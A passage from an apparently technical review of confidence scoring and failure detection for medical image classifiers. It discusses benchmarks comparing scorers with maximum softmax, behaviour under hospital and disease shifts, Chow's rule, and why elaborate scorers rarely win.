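TrustScore did well on some datasets but significantly worse than the baseline on TissueMNIST and RSNA. To find out why, Bernhardt and colleagues plotted the training images' features in two dimensions using t-SNE, a technique that tries to keep similar images close together. The classes were less clearly separated on these two datasets.

Where classes overlap, the nearest training image from another class can be almost as close as the nearest one from the predicted class. If these distances are 2.1 and 2.0 units, TrustScore is their ratio, 1.05, and one unusual training image could push it below 1. Classifiers also tend to make mistakes where classes overlap, so the score becomes unreliable on the images where a hospital needs it. The evidence for this explanation is limited because it comes from inspecting six t-SNE maps after seeing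 the results, and t-SNE can distort distances.

DUQ was hard to train as a classifier on EyePACS and BUSI, so its results there are weak evidence about its confidence score. On EyePACS, its diagnostic AUROC was only 0.730. On BUSI, its accuracy was 0.561 with a standard deviation of 0.000 over five runs. Since a single test image changes accuracy by 0.006, all five runs must have classified the same number of images correctly. One likely explanation is that DUQ gave every image the same label. On OrganAMNIST, by contrast, DUQ classified better than the ordinary network.

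To check whether the finding held for other networks, Bernhardt and colleagues repeated the comparison with two more standard architectures, DenseNet-121 and WideResNet-50. Again, no scorer outperformed the softmax baseline. They left out SWAG, ConfidNet and DUQ because each requires separate training, which would have taken too much computation. ConfidNet was the only learned scorer in the benchmark, so learned scorers were tested only on ResNets.

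Bernhardt and colleagues write that, when training ConfidNet, they kept the version with the lowest average precision for detecting errors on the validation images. Higher average precision is better, so this would be the worst version. "Lowest" is probably a slip for "highest", but if they meant it literally, the comparison was unfair to ConfidNet.

### What "no consistent improvement" claims

Bernhardt and colleagues' conclusion concerns consistency across datasets, so it is compatible with a scorer that beats softmax on two datasets and loses on two others, as well as with one that ties on all six. Testing eight alternative scorers on six datasets gives 48 possible comparisons, so a few wins would probably occur by chance. The paper also makes no claim about scorers it did not test.

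A hospital with one classifier could reasonably choose ConfidNet or an ensemble if that worked best on its own images, even if other scorers do better elsewhere. But the benchmark gives little reason to expect that a scorer that works well on CT slices will also work well on ultrasound. Bernhardt and colleagues therefore recommend testing any failure detector on the task the hospital will use it for.

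Such a test needs many labelled errors. With 1,000 images, 100 of them misclassified, and a true failure AUROC of 0.80, the measured value could easily be off by 0.045 in either direction. Comparing two scorers on the same images reduces the noise, because a run of unusually difficult cases affects both. Even so, a hospital would have trouble confirming an AUROC difference of 0.01 or 0.02.

Researchers still regard the softmax baseline as hard to beat. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (October 2026), a paper on scores that measure how stable a prediction is under small changes, reviews earlier evaluations and concludes that elaborate alternatives rarely outperform scores from a single pass. This conclusion reflects current opinion but doesn't add a new medical test of the 2022 result.

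*Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (July 2026), a study of brain tumours in MRI scans, looks more favourable to dropout. It reports an AURC of 0.010 to 0.011 for dropout entropy, with about 98% accuracy on the 95% of scans that the system accepted. A single-pass confidence output collapsed on the same task. Dropout can be useful for referral in this setting, but beating a collapsed scorer is much easier than beating maximum softmax, so the result does not contradict the benchmark.

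### Tiny images, few errors and a change of hospital

Three of the six datasets use 28×28-pixel images. A 224×224 image has 64 times as many pixels, and doctors look at even larger images. Bernhardt and colleagues justify the small images by saying that they allow quick experiments with large test sets and that even simple networks classify them fairly well. Those are fair reasons to compare scorers on them, but some errors probably occur because shrinking removed the detail that distinguishes the classes. A scorer that detects those errors might not detect the ones a clinical system makes.

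BUSI has the opposite weakness, with larger images but few of them. At an accuracy of 0.74, the softmax network makes only about 41 errors on the 156 test images. A failure AUROC of 0.75 would then have a margin of error of about ±0.09. The box plots show variation between training runs, so they probably leave out most of this uncertainty.

The BUSI images were also split at random into training, validation and test sets. If images of the same patient ended up in both the training and test sets, the classifier would look more accurate than it is. TrustScore might benefit as well, because the nearest training image could be another picture of the same breast. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction*, the brain tumour study, grouped scans by patient or duplicate before splitting them, and notes that other studies with accuracies of 98% to 99% had split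 image by image.

PathMNIST's training and test images come from different clinical centres, although Bernhardt and colleagues present their benchmark as a test of in-domain failure detection. Some of the errors may therefore come from an acquisition shift, meaning differences in how the centres prepare and scan tissue, and the benchmark cannot separate these from ordinary mistakes.

*FailCatcher* (Steinmetz and colleagues, 2026) makes it possible to separate these effects. It provides tools for testing scorers on eight MedMNIST tasks and on external images, including organs from a separate collection of abdominal CT scans. Researchers can train a classifier on OrganAMNIST, then measure failure detection on that dataset's test set and on the external scans. The toolkit scores an ensemble by the standard deviation of its members' predictions, whereas Bernhardt and colleagues used the members'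 average softmax. This choice could affect how the scorers rank, as it did in Jebeli and colleagues' retinal comparison.

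## What happens when images come from another hospital or show another disease variant?

Bernhardt and colleagues tested scorers mostly on images from the same sources as the training data. A hospital that buys a classifier usually has different scanners and patients, and some of those patients will have forms of a disease that were missing from the training data. In 2023, Bungert and colleagues tested nine scorers under such changes. Monte Carlo dropout usually did slightly better than maximum softmax, but the other methods did not do so reliably. The change of images mattered far more than the choice of scorer.

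### Building the shifts

The benchmark uses four public image sources. From each, Bungert and colleagues set aside some images as a target domain, which represents the setting where a hospital would use the classifier. They trained on the rest.

| Images | Data and task | Network | Held out as a new site or batch | Held out as a new disease variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions (dermoscopy) | Four pooled collections; benign or malignant | EfficientNet-B4 | Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, or Hospital Clínic Barcelona | Keratoses |
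| Chest X-rays | CheXpert, ChestX-ray14 and MIMIC; the classes common to all three | DenseNet-121 | ChestX-ray14, or CheXpert | None |
| Cells under a fluorescence microscope | RxRx1; many classes | DenseNet-161 | 10 of 51 imaging batches | None |
| Lung nodules on CT | LIDC-IDRI; benign or malignant | DenseNet-161 | None | Spiky nodules, or nodules with a low texture rating |

The keratoses include a benign kind and actinic keratosis, which the benchmark counts as malignant. The nodule variants are based on ratings from the same four readers who rated malignancy. A nodule belongs to the spiky group if its spiculation rating is above 2, and to the low-texture group if its texture rating is below 3.

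Bungert and colleagues also damaged images from all four sources. They changed the brightness, added motion blur or random noise, or warped the picture slightly, each at several intensities.

Some of these shifts are more realistic than others. The cell images come from laboratory experiments, so a new batch is only loosely comparable to a new hospital. In the chest X-ray task, a new site has different patients, different machines and a different method of extracting labels from written reports, so some of the "failures" there may be disagreements between two labelling methods. The lung task uses five neighbouring CT slices from each nodule, so it has far fewer independent cases than images.

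Bungert and colleagues compared nine confidence scores: maximum softmax, predictive entropy, three dropout scores, ConfidNet, the Deep Gamblers reservation, DeVries and Taylor's confidence branch, and a hybrid. The hybrid trains the network with the Deep Gamblers loss but ignores the reservation and uses the mean softmax over dropout passes. They did not include deep ensembles. They tuned the learning rate and weight decay for validation accuracy.

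### Thirteen comparisons with maximum softmax

The table gives AURC (lower is better) as a percentage, averaged over three training runs. The corruption rows are averages over all kinds and intensities of corruption, and the rows for new sites and variants are averages over the held-out groups.

| Images and condition | Maximum softmax | Dropout, mean softmax | ConfidNet | Deep Gamblers reservation | Deep Gamblers with dropout | Confidence branch |
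|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, in-domain | 15.3 | 14.9 | 15.1 | 19.4 | 14.4 | 14.7 |
| Chest X-ray, corrupted | 18.6 | 17.9 | 18.5 | 26.5 | 19.0 | 18.4 |
| Chest X-ray, new site | 23.1 | 22.1 | 22.8 | 32.8 | 24.4 | 23.5 |
| Skin, in-domain | 0.544 | 0.544 | 0.581 | 0.814 | 0.611 | 0.801 |
| Skin, corrupted | 0.913 | 0.913 | 0.979 | 1.46 | 0.893 | 1.08 |
| Skin, new site | 0.799 | 0.799 | 0.806 | 1.32 | 0.787 | 0.882 |
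| Skin, new variant | 49.3 | 49.3 | 51.1 | 46.8 | 50.1 | 45.5 |
| Cells, in-domain | 13.3 | 12.6 | 21.9 | 10.6 | 7.46 | 12.9 |
| Cells, corrupted | 55.6 | 56.5 | 63.7 | 55.0 | 54.3 | 62.3 |
| Cells, new batch | 32.4 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 38.1 | 33.2 | 51.4 |
| Lung nodule, in-domain | 6.69 | 5.80 | 5.77 | 4.94 | 3.97 | 4.99 |
| Lung nodule, corrupted | 8.18 | 7.13 | 7.50 | 8.95 | 9.04 | 9.41 |
| Lung nodule, new variant | 12.1 | 11.5 | 15.7 | 15.0 | 12.9 | 20.2 |

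Bungert and colleagues conclude that no method from the literature beats maximum softmax across this range of conditions, but also that dropout can improve it and is the best method overall. Both statements can hold because dropout's mean softmax has a lower AURC than maximum softmax in eight of the 13 rows, the same AURC in four and a higher AURC in one. The learned scorers have a higher AURC than maximum softmax more often than a lower one. ConfidNet and the confidence branch each have a lower AURC in five rows, and the reservation does in four. The hybrid has a lower AURC in six.

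Dropout's gains are modest. On chest X-rays, moving to a new site raises the AURC of maximum softmax by 7.8 percentage points, and dropout removes one of those points. The three-run averages have no measure of spread, so a gap of a few tenths of a point may be due to chance. AURC also depends on accuracy and gives heavy weight to a few confident errors, so some of dropout's advantage may come from better predictions after averaging the passes.

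In-domain results poorly predict how well a scorer works after a shift. Of the six scorers in the table, maximum softmax and dropout had the two highest (worst) AURCs on ordinary lung nodules but the two lowest (best) on the unseen nodule types. The confidence branch fell in the ranking, with its AURC rising from 4.99% to 20.2%. The hybrid had the best in-domain score but did worse than maximum softmax on both corrupted nodules and new variants. The Deep Gamblers methods and the confidence branch also change how the classifier learns, so the classifiers themselves may have been less robust.

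On cell images from new batches, ConfidNet's AURC was 61.9%, almost twice that of maximum softmax. The classifier is less likely to explain this result, because developers train ConfidNet on top of a finished network. If the network labelled about 60% of these images wrongly, random scores would also give an AURC of about 60%. The relationship ConfidNet learned between features and errors may not have applied to the new batches.

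### Did the classifier fail on keratoses, or the scorer?

On skin lesions, every scorer had an AURC below 1% in the in-domain test, but between 45.5% and 51.1% on keratoses. Labelling each lesion by coin toss and assigning confidence at random would give an AURC of 50%.

AURC alone does not separate a failed classifier from a failed ranking, but it does limit the possibilities. Suppose the classifier has an error rate r. In the worst possible ranking, every error has higher confidence than every correct prediction. Selective risk is then 100% until coverage reaches r, and r/c at any higher coverage c. The area under this curve is

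r + r ln(1/r) = r(1 − ln r).

For an error rate r, the best possible ranking gives the AURC* from the earlier section on grading, r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r). An AURC of 49.3% can lie between the values for the best and worst possible rankings only if the error rate is between about 18% and 81%. The in-domain AURC of 0.544% is possible only if the error rate is at most 10%. The classifier therefore had a higher error rate on keratoses, whether or not its ranking also got worse.

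The low end of the range is implausible because it requires the scorer to rank every error above every correct prediction. If about half the labels were wrong, the scores were roughly as good as random. It is also plausible that the classifier systematically labelled the benign keratoses as malignant, since they resemble the malignant lesions in the training data. If it got, say, 65% wrong this way, the scores could still have been somewhat informative. A better scorer would not have made the system usable in either case, because even a perfect scorer would have to refer every misclassified keratosis, which means about half of them in the first case and 65% in the second.

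The class mix may account for part of the jump. Malignant lesions are rare in ISIC 2020, the largest of the four skin collections, so a classifier can miss many of them and still have a low error rate. For the same reason, the AURCs below 1% are weaker evidence of safety than they look. Bungert and colleagues report substantial rates of silent failure in three of the four tasks. The exception is presumably the skin task, and a measure that gave missed cancers more weight might well have shown substantial silent failure there too.

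The size of the AURC also calls for caution because it covers only keratoses, which in a clinic would arrive mixed with other lesions. Suppose 1,000 patients include 100 with keratoses, half of them wrongly labelled, and the clinic refers the 200 cases with the lowest confidence. If one scorer gives all the keratoses very low confidence, the clinic refers every one and catches all 50 errors. If another gives them the same spread of confidence as the other lesions, the clinic refers about 20 of them and catches about 10 errors. Yet both scorers would have an AURC of 50% on the keratoses alone if each ranked them randomly among themselves.

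The conference poster by Bungert and colleagues shows two benign keratoses that the classifier labelled malignant with a confidence of 1.00. These are the most confident failures, chosen as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how many others a threshold would have caught.

### Identical results for dropout and softmax on skin images

In all four skin conditions, every dropout score has the same AURC as maximum softmax to three significant figures. The equivalence for two-class tasks does not explain this match. Even expected entropy matches, although it differed slightly from the other dropout scores on lung nodules. If dropout had been switching off random units, at least a few of the thousands of lesions should have changed places in the confidence ranking, which would have changed AURCs this small.

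The most likely explanation is that dropout was not active at test time, which made the passes identical or nearly so. This can happen because Monte Carlo dropout needs the network in testing mode with only dropout turned back on, and some implementations of EfficientNet apply dropout through a function call that a search for dropout layers would miss. A copying error in the table is also possible, though the poster by Bungert and colleagues shows the same values. The paper's main text gives no reason.

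The skin rows should therefore not count as evidence that dropout fails to help. Without them, dropout's mean softmax beats maximum softmax in eight of nine comparisons. The case for dropout is somewhat stronger than it first appears from the table, although several of the gains are small and come from the same few networks.

### Opposite results at two sites

The averages hide some reversals in ranking. For example, of the two held-out skin clinics, the confidence branch beat every other scorer at Memorial Sloan Kettering but did comparatively badly at Barcelona. Neither result matches its average in the table, 0.882%, which makes it look slightly worse than maximum softmax at new sites in general.

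Brightness had a similar effect on chest X-rays. Bungert and colleagues found that dropout made results worse on darkened images for all scorers and at all intensities, but improved results on brightened ones. On lung nodules, the Deep Gamblers reservation averaged over dropout passes did best on bright images, dark images and spiky nodules. It was the worst scorer on noisy images and did worse than other scorers on nodules with a low texture rating.

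Bungert and colleagues think these patterns suggest that making a system reliable in one new setting may make it vulnerable in another. Some of the patterns could also be due to chance. With nine scorers, many conditions and three runs, the best scorer would sometimes change between conditions even if all the scorers were equally good. The brightness result is harder to attribute to chance because it held at every intensity, but all the intensities were tested with the same networks and underlying X-rays, so the results are not independent.

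Because of these reversals, a hospital group that tests a scorer successfully at one new site has limited evidence that it will work at the next. A scorer that passes a test on overexposed X-rays may need a separate test on underexposed ones.

### Looking at the silent failures

AURC measures the size of the problem but doesn't show which images cause it. To help find them, Bungert and colleagues built SF-Visuals, an interactive tool that shows where a classifier's confident errors lie among its other cases.

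The tool starts from the network's internal features, which can number in the hundreds or thousands per image. It reduces them to 50 with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation, and then to three with t-SNE. Each image becomes a dot in a three-dimensional plot. A user can colour the dots by class, by site, or by whether the classifier and scorer were right, and click on a dot to see its image.

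A second view summarises a group, such as benign lesions from one clinic. The tool divides the group's dots into nine clusters and shows the image nearest the centre of each. A third view shows the two errors with the highest confidence. For damaged images, the user can also follow one image as the damage increases.

In the plot, some malignant lesions from Memorial Sloan Kettering fell deep inside the cluster of benign training lesions because they were smaller, brighter and rounder than the malignant lesions in the training data. The classifier labelled one of them benign, and ConfidNet gave that prediction a confidence of 1.0. In the same set of examples, ConfidNet gave 0.92 to a correct prediction that the system accepted, 0.62 to a correct one that the system referred, and 0.50 to an error that the system caught.

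Most of the silent failures from this clinic lay at the boundary between the benign and malignant clusters, where a good scorer should give low confidence because the classes are hard to tell apart. Others lay far inside the wrong cluster, and some were outliers. In the boundary region, Bungert and colleagues also found a layer of errors that the scorer did catch, followed by a layer of correct predictions with needlessly low confidence.

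A better scorer might catch errors at the boundary, because the features already place the image between two classes. But a malignant lesion in the middle of the benign cluster has features much like those of a benign lesion, so any scorer that relies on the same features will have difficulty detecting the error. To fix such errors, the developers would probably need more training images of that kind or a different network. The most confident in-domain skin error was of this sort, and Bungert and colleagues suggest that either the lesion type was underrepresented or the reference label was wrong.

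The lung images showed a similar pattern even without a shift. The most confident errors were malignant nodules that looked like typical benign ones, and benign nodules that looked like typical malignant ones. In the cluster images, the typical malignant nodule was small, bright and round, while benign ones were larger, darker and less compact. Radiologists usually associate larger nodules with a higher risk of cancer, so either these few images are unrepresentative or the network had learned something odd about the dataset. The tool is useful for finding such mismatches, but only if the person using it has clinical knowledge. Bungert and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their chest X-ray analysis, where they could not relate the blur at the new site to particular diseases.

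Image damage could make the classifier more confident as well as wrong. The poster by Bungert and colleagues shows malignant lesions and nodules in increasingly bright images. While the predictions were still correct, the displayed confidences ranged from 0.53 to 0.75. After the predicted label switched to benign, they were 0.67, 0.99 and 1.00. A system with a confidence threshold of 0.80 would have referred these cases when the images were clear, but accepted two of the wrong predictions once the images were too bright.

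In another example, a network labelled a benign lesion from a new clinic as malignant. Maximum softmax gave this prediction a confidence of 0.55, so a clinician would probably have seen it, whereas Deep Gamblers gave it a confidence of 1. The difference comes entirely from the scorer, because both methods scored the same prediction from the same network.

These visualizations are illustrative. The views show only the most confident errors, and t-SNE can distort distances, so the plots cannot be used to estimate what share of silent failures comes from each location.

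### Lymph nodes from a new hospital

Bungert and colleagues took their method from FD-Shifts, a 2022 benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues. FD-Shifts tests a classifier and its scorer together, both on in-domain images and under several kinds of shift, including corrupted images, unseen varieties of known classes and entirely new classes. Most of its images show everyday objects or animals. It also includes CAMELYON, the lymph node patches described earlier, although Bungert and colleagues write that it has no biomedical tasks. The shifted test for CAMELYON uses tissue from a hospital that is not represented in the training set.

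With a convolutional network, ConfidNet did slightly better than the other scorers at the new hospital. It did badly in this kind of setting on cell images a year later, so the small lead is weak evidence about ConfidNet in general.

The difference was much larger with the vision transformer. Monte Carlo dropout had the best AURC on in-domain patches, but at the new hospital it did far worse than maximum softmax, with an AURC of 30.4% compared with 6.25%.

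This result can't be blamed on the dropout passes alone, because Jaeger and colleagues fine-tuned the dropout transformer separately from the one they used for maximum softmax, and at a different learning rate. The two networks therefore had different weights, and fine-tuning can strongly affect how well a pretrained network performs on unfamiliar images. Switching dropout on and off in the same trained network would separate the effects of dropout and fine-tuning. Bungert and colleagues trained every network with dropout, and dropout was slightly better than maximum softmax at new chest X-ray sites and on new cell batches. Together, the benchmarks show that training choices can outweigh the benefits of dropout, but not that dropout is dangerous at a new hospital.

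### An ensemble on carotid ultrasound

Neither benchmark included deep ensembles, which had performed better than dropout when Band and colleagues moved their retinal classifiers from American to Indian images. In *Comparative assessment of uncertainty-aware deep learning methods for atherosclerosis risk stratification* (2025), Sarafi, Ganitidis and colleagues compared the two methods on ultrasound images of the carotid arteries, which supply the brain. The classifier had to separate patients at high cardiovascular risk from those at low risk.

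The dropout system and the ensemble were trained on CUBS, a collection of 1,378 images from 689 patients, with a fifth of it kept for testing. They were then applied, without further training, to 87 images from Attikon University Hospital in Greece. As an extreme test, they were also applied to 780 breast ultrasound images. The dropout system ran each image 110 times through the final layers of a pretrained InceptionV3 network. The ensemble averaged the predictions of three networks with different architectures and used the entropy of the average as its uncertainty.

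The last two rows of the table give the chance that an image from the other source has higher uncertainty than a CUBS image.

| | Monte Carlo dropout | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic AUROC, CUBS | 0.595 | 0.649 |
| Diagnostic AUROC, Attikon | 0.626 | 0.467 |
| Failure AUROC, CUBS | 0.593 | 0.751 |
| Failure AUROC, Attikon | 0.547 | 0.445 |
| Higher uncertainty on Attikon images | 0.793 | 0.787 |
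| Higher uncertainty on breast images | 0.959 | 0.764 |

On familiar images, the ensemble was clearly better at detecting its own errors. At the other hospital, its failure AUROC fell below 0.5, so its wrong predictions had slightly higher confidence than its correct ones. Sarafi and colleagues conclude that dropout is more robust to the change.

The evidence for that ranking is thin. With 87 images, a failure AUROC near 0.5 has a margin of error of at least ±0.12, so both Attikon results are compatible with chance. The classifiers were already weak on CUBS, where their precision and recall imply an accuracy of about 54% for dropout and 74% for the ensemble. Labelling every patient low-risk would have been about 73% accurate. The two methods also used different networks, and neither had a maximum softmax baseline.

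The two hospitals differed in how they defined high risk as well as in their scanners. In CUBS, high risk meant a cardiovascular event at the start of the study or within three years, and 27% of images were high-risk. At Attikon, it meant symptoms or a narrowing of more than 70%, and 77% of images were high-risk. A prediction could be wrong at Attikon simply because the label had a different meaning.

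In this study, uncertainty was better at detecting a shift in the images than at finding errors. Both systems tended to be more uncertain about Attikon images than about CUBS images, with a separation of about 0.79. Sarafi and colleagues call this a meaningful signal, and it could warn staff that the images are unfamiliar to the classifier. But within the Attikon images, uncertainty hardly distinguished wrong predictions from right ones. If the hospital kept the original threshold, it would probably refer more patients without making the accepted predictions any safer.

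### Does the threshold still work at the new hospital?

AURC and failure AUROC do not depend on a threshold, so they cannot show whether a confidence threshold chosen at the old hospital will work at the new one. For example, a scorer can rank correct predictions above most errors at the new hospital while giving all cases higher confidence than before. Its failure AUROC would be high, but the old threshold would accept too many errors.

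The threshold-setting algorithm that Jaeger and colleagues tried began to exceed its error limit when the images were corrupted. They tested it only with ConfidNet on CIFAR-100, so the size of the effect does not carry over to medical images. The cause still applies, because the algorithm's guarantee assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as the validation images, and images from a new hospital violate that assumption.

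At a fixed confidence threshold, the error rate among accepted predictions can rise because the classifier becomes less accurate or because the confidence scorer gets worse at flagging its mistakes. Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate at the original hospital, and the threshold accepts 80% of correct predictions and 40% of wrong ones. At a new hospital, accuracy falls to 80%. If the scorer is unaffected, the threshold still accepts 40% of wrong predictions. If the scorer also gets worse, that share could rise to 60%.

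| Per 1,000 images | Original hospital | New hospital, only accuracy falls | New hospital, confidence in errors also rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions accepted | 720 | 640 | 640 |
| Silent failures | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| Coverage | 76% | 72% | 76% |
| Selective risk | 5.3% | 11.1% | 15.8% |

In the last column, selective risk is three times as high as at the original hospital, while coverage is the same. Staff who tracked only the number of referrals would miss this, because the classifier still accepts the same share of cases but gets more of them wrong. In the middle column, coverage drops by four points, which staff could easily mistake for a run of difficult cases.

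The new hospital therefore needs reference labels for some of its own accepted cases. If it checked 100 of them at random and investigated whenever at least 11 were wrong, it would have a more than 90% chance of detecting the rise to 15.8%, and about a 2% chance of a false alarm if selective risk were still 5.3%. That is a manageable amount of work to detect a change that affects the whole hospital, but an unseen disease variant is harder to detect this way. If keratoses made up 2% of the accepted cases and the classifier mislabelled half of them, they would add only about one error to the 100.

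## When can a scorer beat maximum softmax?

In the benchmarks so far, elaborate scorers beat maximum softmax on some datasets and lose to it on others. According to decision theory, a scorer can beat maximum softmax only if the softmax output ranks some cases in the wrong order.

### Chow's rule

In 1957, C. Chow worked out when a machine that reads printed characters should decline to answer, and his rule applies to any classifier. Let P(k | x) be the true class probability, meaning the share of patients with diagnosis k among all patients whose image would look exactly like x. If the classifier predicts class j, its chance of error is 1 − P(j | x). This is smallest when j is the most probable class, so even the best possible classifier errs on image x with probability

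e(x) = 1 − the largest P(k | x).

Suppose an error has a loss of 1 and a referral has a loss of t. Accepting the prediction has an expected loss of e(x), so the system should accept whenever e(x) is at most t. If t is 0.1, for example, it should accept a prediction when the predicted class has a probability of at least 0.90.

Suppose the softmax output equals the true class probabilities, so that e(x) is one minus maximum softmax. If the system accepts a fixed number of cases, the expected number of silent failures is the sum of e(x) over those cases. Whenever an accepted case has a higher e(x) than a referred one, swapping the two lowers the sum. Accepting the cases with the highest maximum softmax therefore minimizes expected silent failures at any coverage. No other scorer that uses only the image can have a better expected AUGRC or, since the classifier is the same, a better failure AUROC.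 A scorer that also used the patient's history might do better, because it would have information not in the image.

Even this ideal scorer misses errors. In the earlier simulation by Bernhardt and colleagues, the highest failure AUROC any scorer could theoretically reach was 5/6, or about 0.83. The overconfident and calibrated models both reached it, so maximum softmax can be the best possible scorer without being well calibrated.

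### How softmax can misorder cases

Conversely, another scorer may be able to beat maximum softmax by a wide margin even when the softmax is well calibrated. Suppose a classifier gives 700 photographs a maximum softmax of exactly 0.9, and 600 of them come from a new camera and 100 from an old one.

| | Images | Maximum softmax | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New camera | 600 | 0.9 | 570 | 30 | 0.95 |
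| Old camera | 100 | 0.9 | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Total | 700 | 0.9 | 630 | 70 | 0.90 |

The classifier would pass a calibration check, because 90% of its predictions are right. But maximum softmax cannot separate the two cameras, so using it to refer 100 of these photographs is the same as picking them at random, and catches about 10 errors. A scorer that could identify the old camera's photographs could refer all 100 of them and catch 40 errors. Its failure AUROC would be 0.74, compared with 0.50 for maximum softmax.

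*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) gives a general upper bound on how far a real system falls short of perfect selection, with four terms: unavoidable label noise among the accepted cases, the classifier's distance from the best possible one, the loss from accepting the wrong cases, and sampling error. A scorer that doesn't change the predictions can reduce only the loss from accepting the wrong cases. A better classifier can reduce that loss too, because its softmax outputs tend to be closer to the true probabilities. The retinal studies fit this pattern, since maximum softmax caught a much larger share of errors with the larger, more accurate networks of Band and colleagues than with the small ones of Filos and colleagues.

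According to *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), a thesis on selective prediction, a scorer must reorder cases, not just rescale the confidence, to select better than maximum softmax. Examples include an ensemble or an additional network that reads the classifier's features.

A change in how common a disease is can also make maximum softmax rank predictions in the wrong order. Suppose developers train a two-class classifier on equal numbers of diseased and healthy eyes, and a clinic uses it where only 10% of eyes are diseased. If diseased eyes look the same in both places, and so do healthy eyes, the odds of disease for any image are nine times lower at the clinic than the softmax output indicates. A prediction of "diseased" at 0.80 then has a 31% chance of being right, while a prediction of "healthy" at 0.80 has a 97% chance, yet both get the same maximum softmax score. The clinic could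 fix this without a new scorer by correcting the probabilities for the new disease rate.

### Do the rivals have any new information?

Maximum softmax may be hard to beat because other scorers mostly reuse information the classifier has already extracted. Entropy and DOCTOR use the softmax output, while TrustScore and ConfidNet use the features from just before the last layer. If those features don't capture a faint pneumothorax, neither TrustScore nor ConfidNet can detect that the classifier missed it.

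The best direct evidence comes from scorers that measure whether a prediction is stable. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* applied six mild changes to each image: rotation, brightness, noise, contrast, blur and JPEG compression. Its consistency score is high when the predicted label stays the same under these changes and the confidence barely moves. Across 201 evaluations on natural and medical images, the score was worse than maximum softmax at detecting errors on clean images in every family of models. For convolutional networks whose pretrained layers stayed fixed, its failure AUROC was 0.057 lower than maximum softmax's, and it took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

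The paper proves part of the reason. A label flips only if another class's logit overtakes the top one, which requires the logits as a whole to move by at least the margin between those two logits divided by √2. The skin photograph from earlier has logits of 3.00, 1.75 and 1.05, so its margin is 1.25 and its logits would have to move by at least 0.88. But the softmax output already reflects the margin, so stability can add information only if the logits of wrong predictions move further than those of right predictions with the same margin. On clean images, the size of the movement detected errors among predictions with similar margins with an AUROC of 0.515, barely above chance.

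Feature-space distance did no better in *ShiftGuard* (2026), which used everyday photographs in ten classes. Maximum softmax and entropy ranked the images almost identically (rank correlation 1.000 after rounding). Feature-space distance carried some information about errors, but combining it with the other two scores made error detection worse. This was a single run, and another way of combining the scores might have worked.

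The explanation for ConfidNet and TrustScore is still a conjecture. Both use the classifier's features, and the last layer of a ResNet-18 compresses 512 of these into one logit per class. That compression could easily discard information that would help to identify errors, such as which camera took the photograph.

### Do learned scorers see too few errors?

The shortage of training errors described earlier could also limit learned scorers. If the classifier labels 99% of 10,000 training images correctly, the scorer has only 100 failures to learn from, and some of those may be images with wrong labels. These 100 failures may also differ from failures on new patients, many of which the classifier would have labeled correctly if it had trained on them.

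Developers could test this explanation by training one scorer on the classifier's training images and another on images held out from that training set. Bernhardt and colleagues did not make this comparison, so the explanation remains a conjecture for medical images. ConfidNet's lead on the CAMELYON lymph node patches suggests that a shortage of errors does not always stop a scorer from doing well.

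Results on natural images give some indirect support. In *ViLU*, Lafon, Karmim and colleagues (2025) trained a scorer for CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with written descriptions of the possible classes. CLIP had not been fitted to the labels of each task, so it should make plenty of ordinary mistakes for a scorer to learn from. The training also gives errors more weight when they are rare, about three times the normal weight if 95% of predictions are right. They report consistent gains over CLIP's highest class probability, which they say other recent methods struggle to beat. But their scorer also takes the descriptions of all the candidate classes as input, so the number of errors may not explain the gains.

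### Are many of the errors impossible to predict?

Some predictions count as failures only because the reference label is doubtful. If readers are evenly split over a lung nodule, the true class probability is about 0.5, and no scorer can determine from the image which label the nodule received.

Wrong labels lower a good scorer's measured AUROC and make scorers look more alike than they are. Suppose 40 of a classifier's 100 counted errors are correct predictions on mislabeled images, with confidence scores like those of other correct predictions. Every scorer then has an AUROC of about 0.5 on these 40 cases. A scorer with an AUROC of 0.90 on the 60 real errors would measure 0.74 overall, and one with 0.80 would measure 0.68. The difference between them shrinks from 0.10 to 0.06, which a small test set could easily fail to detect.

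Doubtful labels affect comparisons between medical classifiers. In *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025) replaced majority votes with the share of annotators who chose each label. An image that six out of ten annotators call positive then counts as 0.6 of a positive case and 0.4 of a negative one. This often changed which of four pretrained networks ranked first on skin-lesion and chest X-ray tasks. On one pneumothorax task, the ordinary AUROC explained less than half of the variation in the AUROC computed with these fractional labels, although four networks are very few for such an estimate.

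This evidence is indirect because Lionetti and colleagues ranked classifiers and did not test confidence scorers. A direct test would have experts relabel the failures in a medical benchmark and then evaluate the scorers again. Doubtful labels would explain why the performance of all scorers is limited, but not why maximum softmax performs as well as methods that need far more computation.

### CUPID on glaucoma and skin lesions

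Before accepting a claim that a new scorer gives better results, a reader should check whether the comparison includes maximum softmax from a well-trained network, whether the classifiers are equally accurate, and whether the same score wins on every dataset. If the networks have very high confidence, the reader should also check that the scores are free of the rounding errors that Jaeger and colleagues found.

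*CUPID* (Xu and Fan, 2026) adds a small network to an already trained classifier and trains it to produce two scores. The aleatoric score is meant to capture noise and ambiguity in the image. It estimates the squared gap between the class probabilities and the correct answer, coded as 1 for the right class and 0 for the others, summed over the classes. For the skin photograph with probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, the squared gap is 0.14 if the lesion is a mole and 1.14 if it is a melanoma.

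If the three probabilities were exactly right, the squared gap would average 0.46, which is the 1 − g that DOCTOR uses. On a two-class task, 1 − g ranks predictions the same way as maximum softmax. The aleatoric score can therefore beat maximum softmax on such a task only by correcting wrong softmax probabilities, as Chow's rule implies.

The epistemic score is meant to capture gaps in what the classifier has learned. The added network is designed to change the image's features as much as possible without changing the classifier's output. If the output changes anyway, the image gets high uncertainty.

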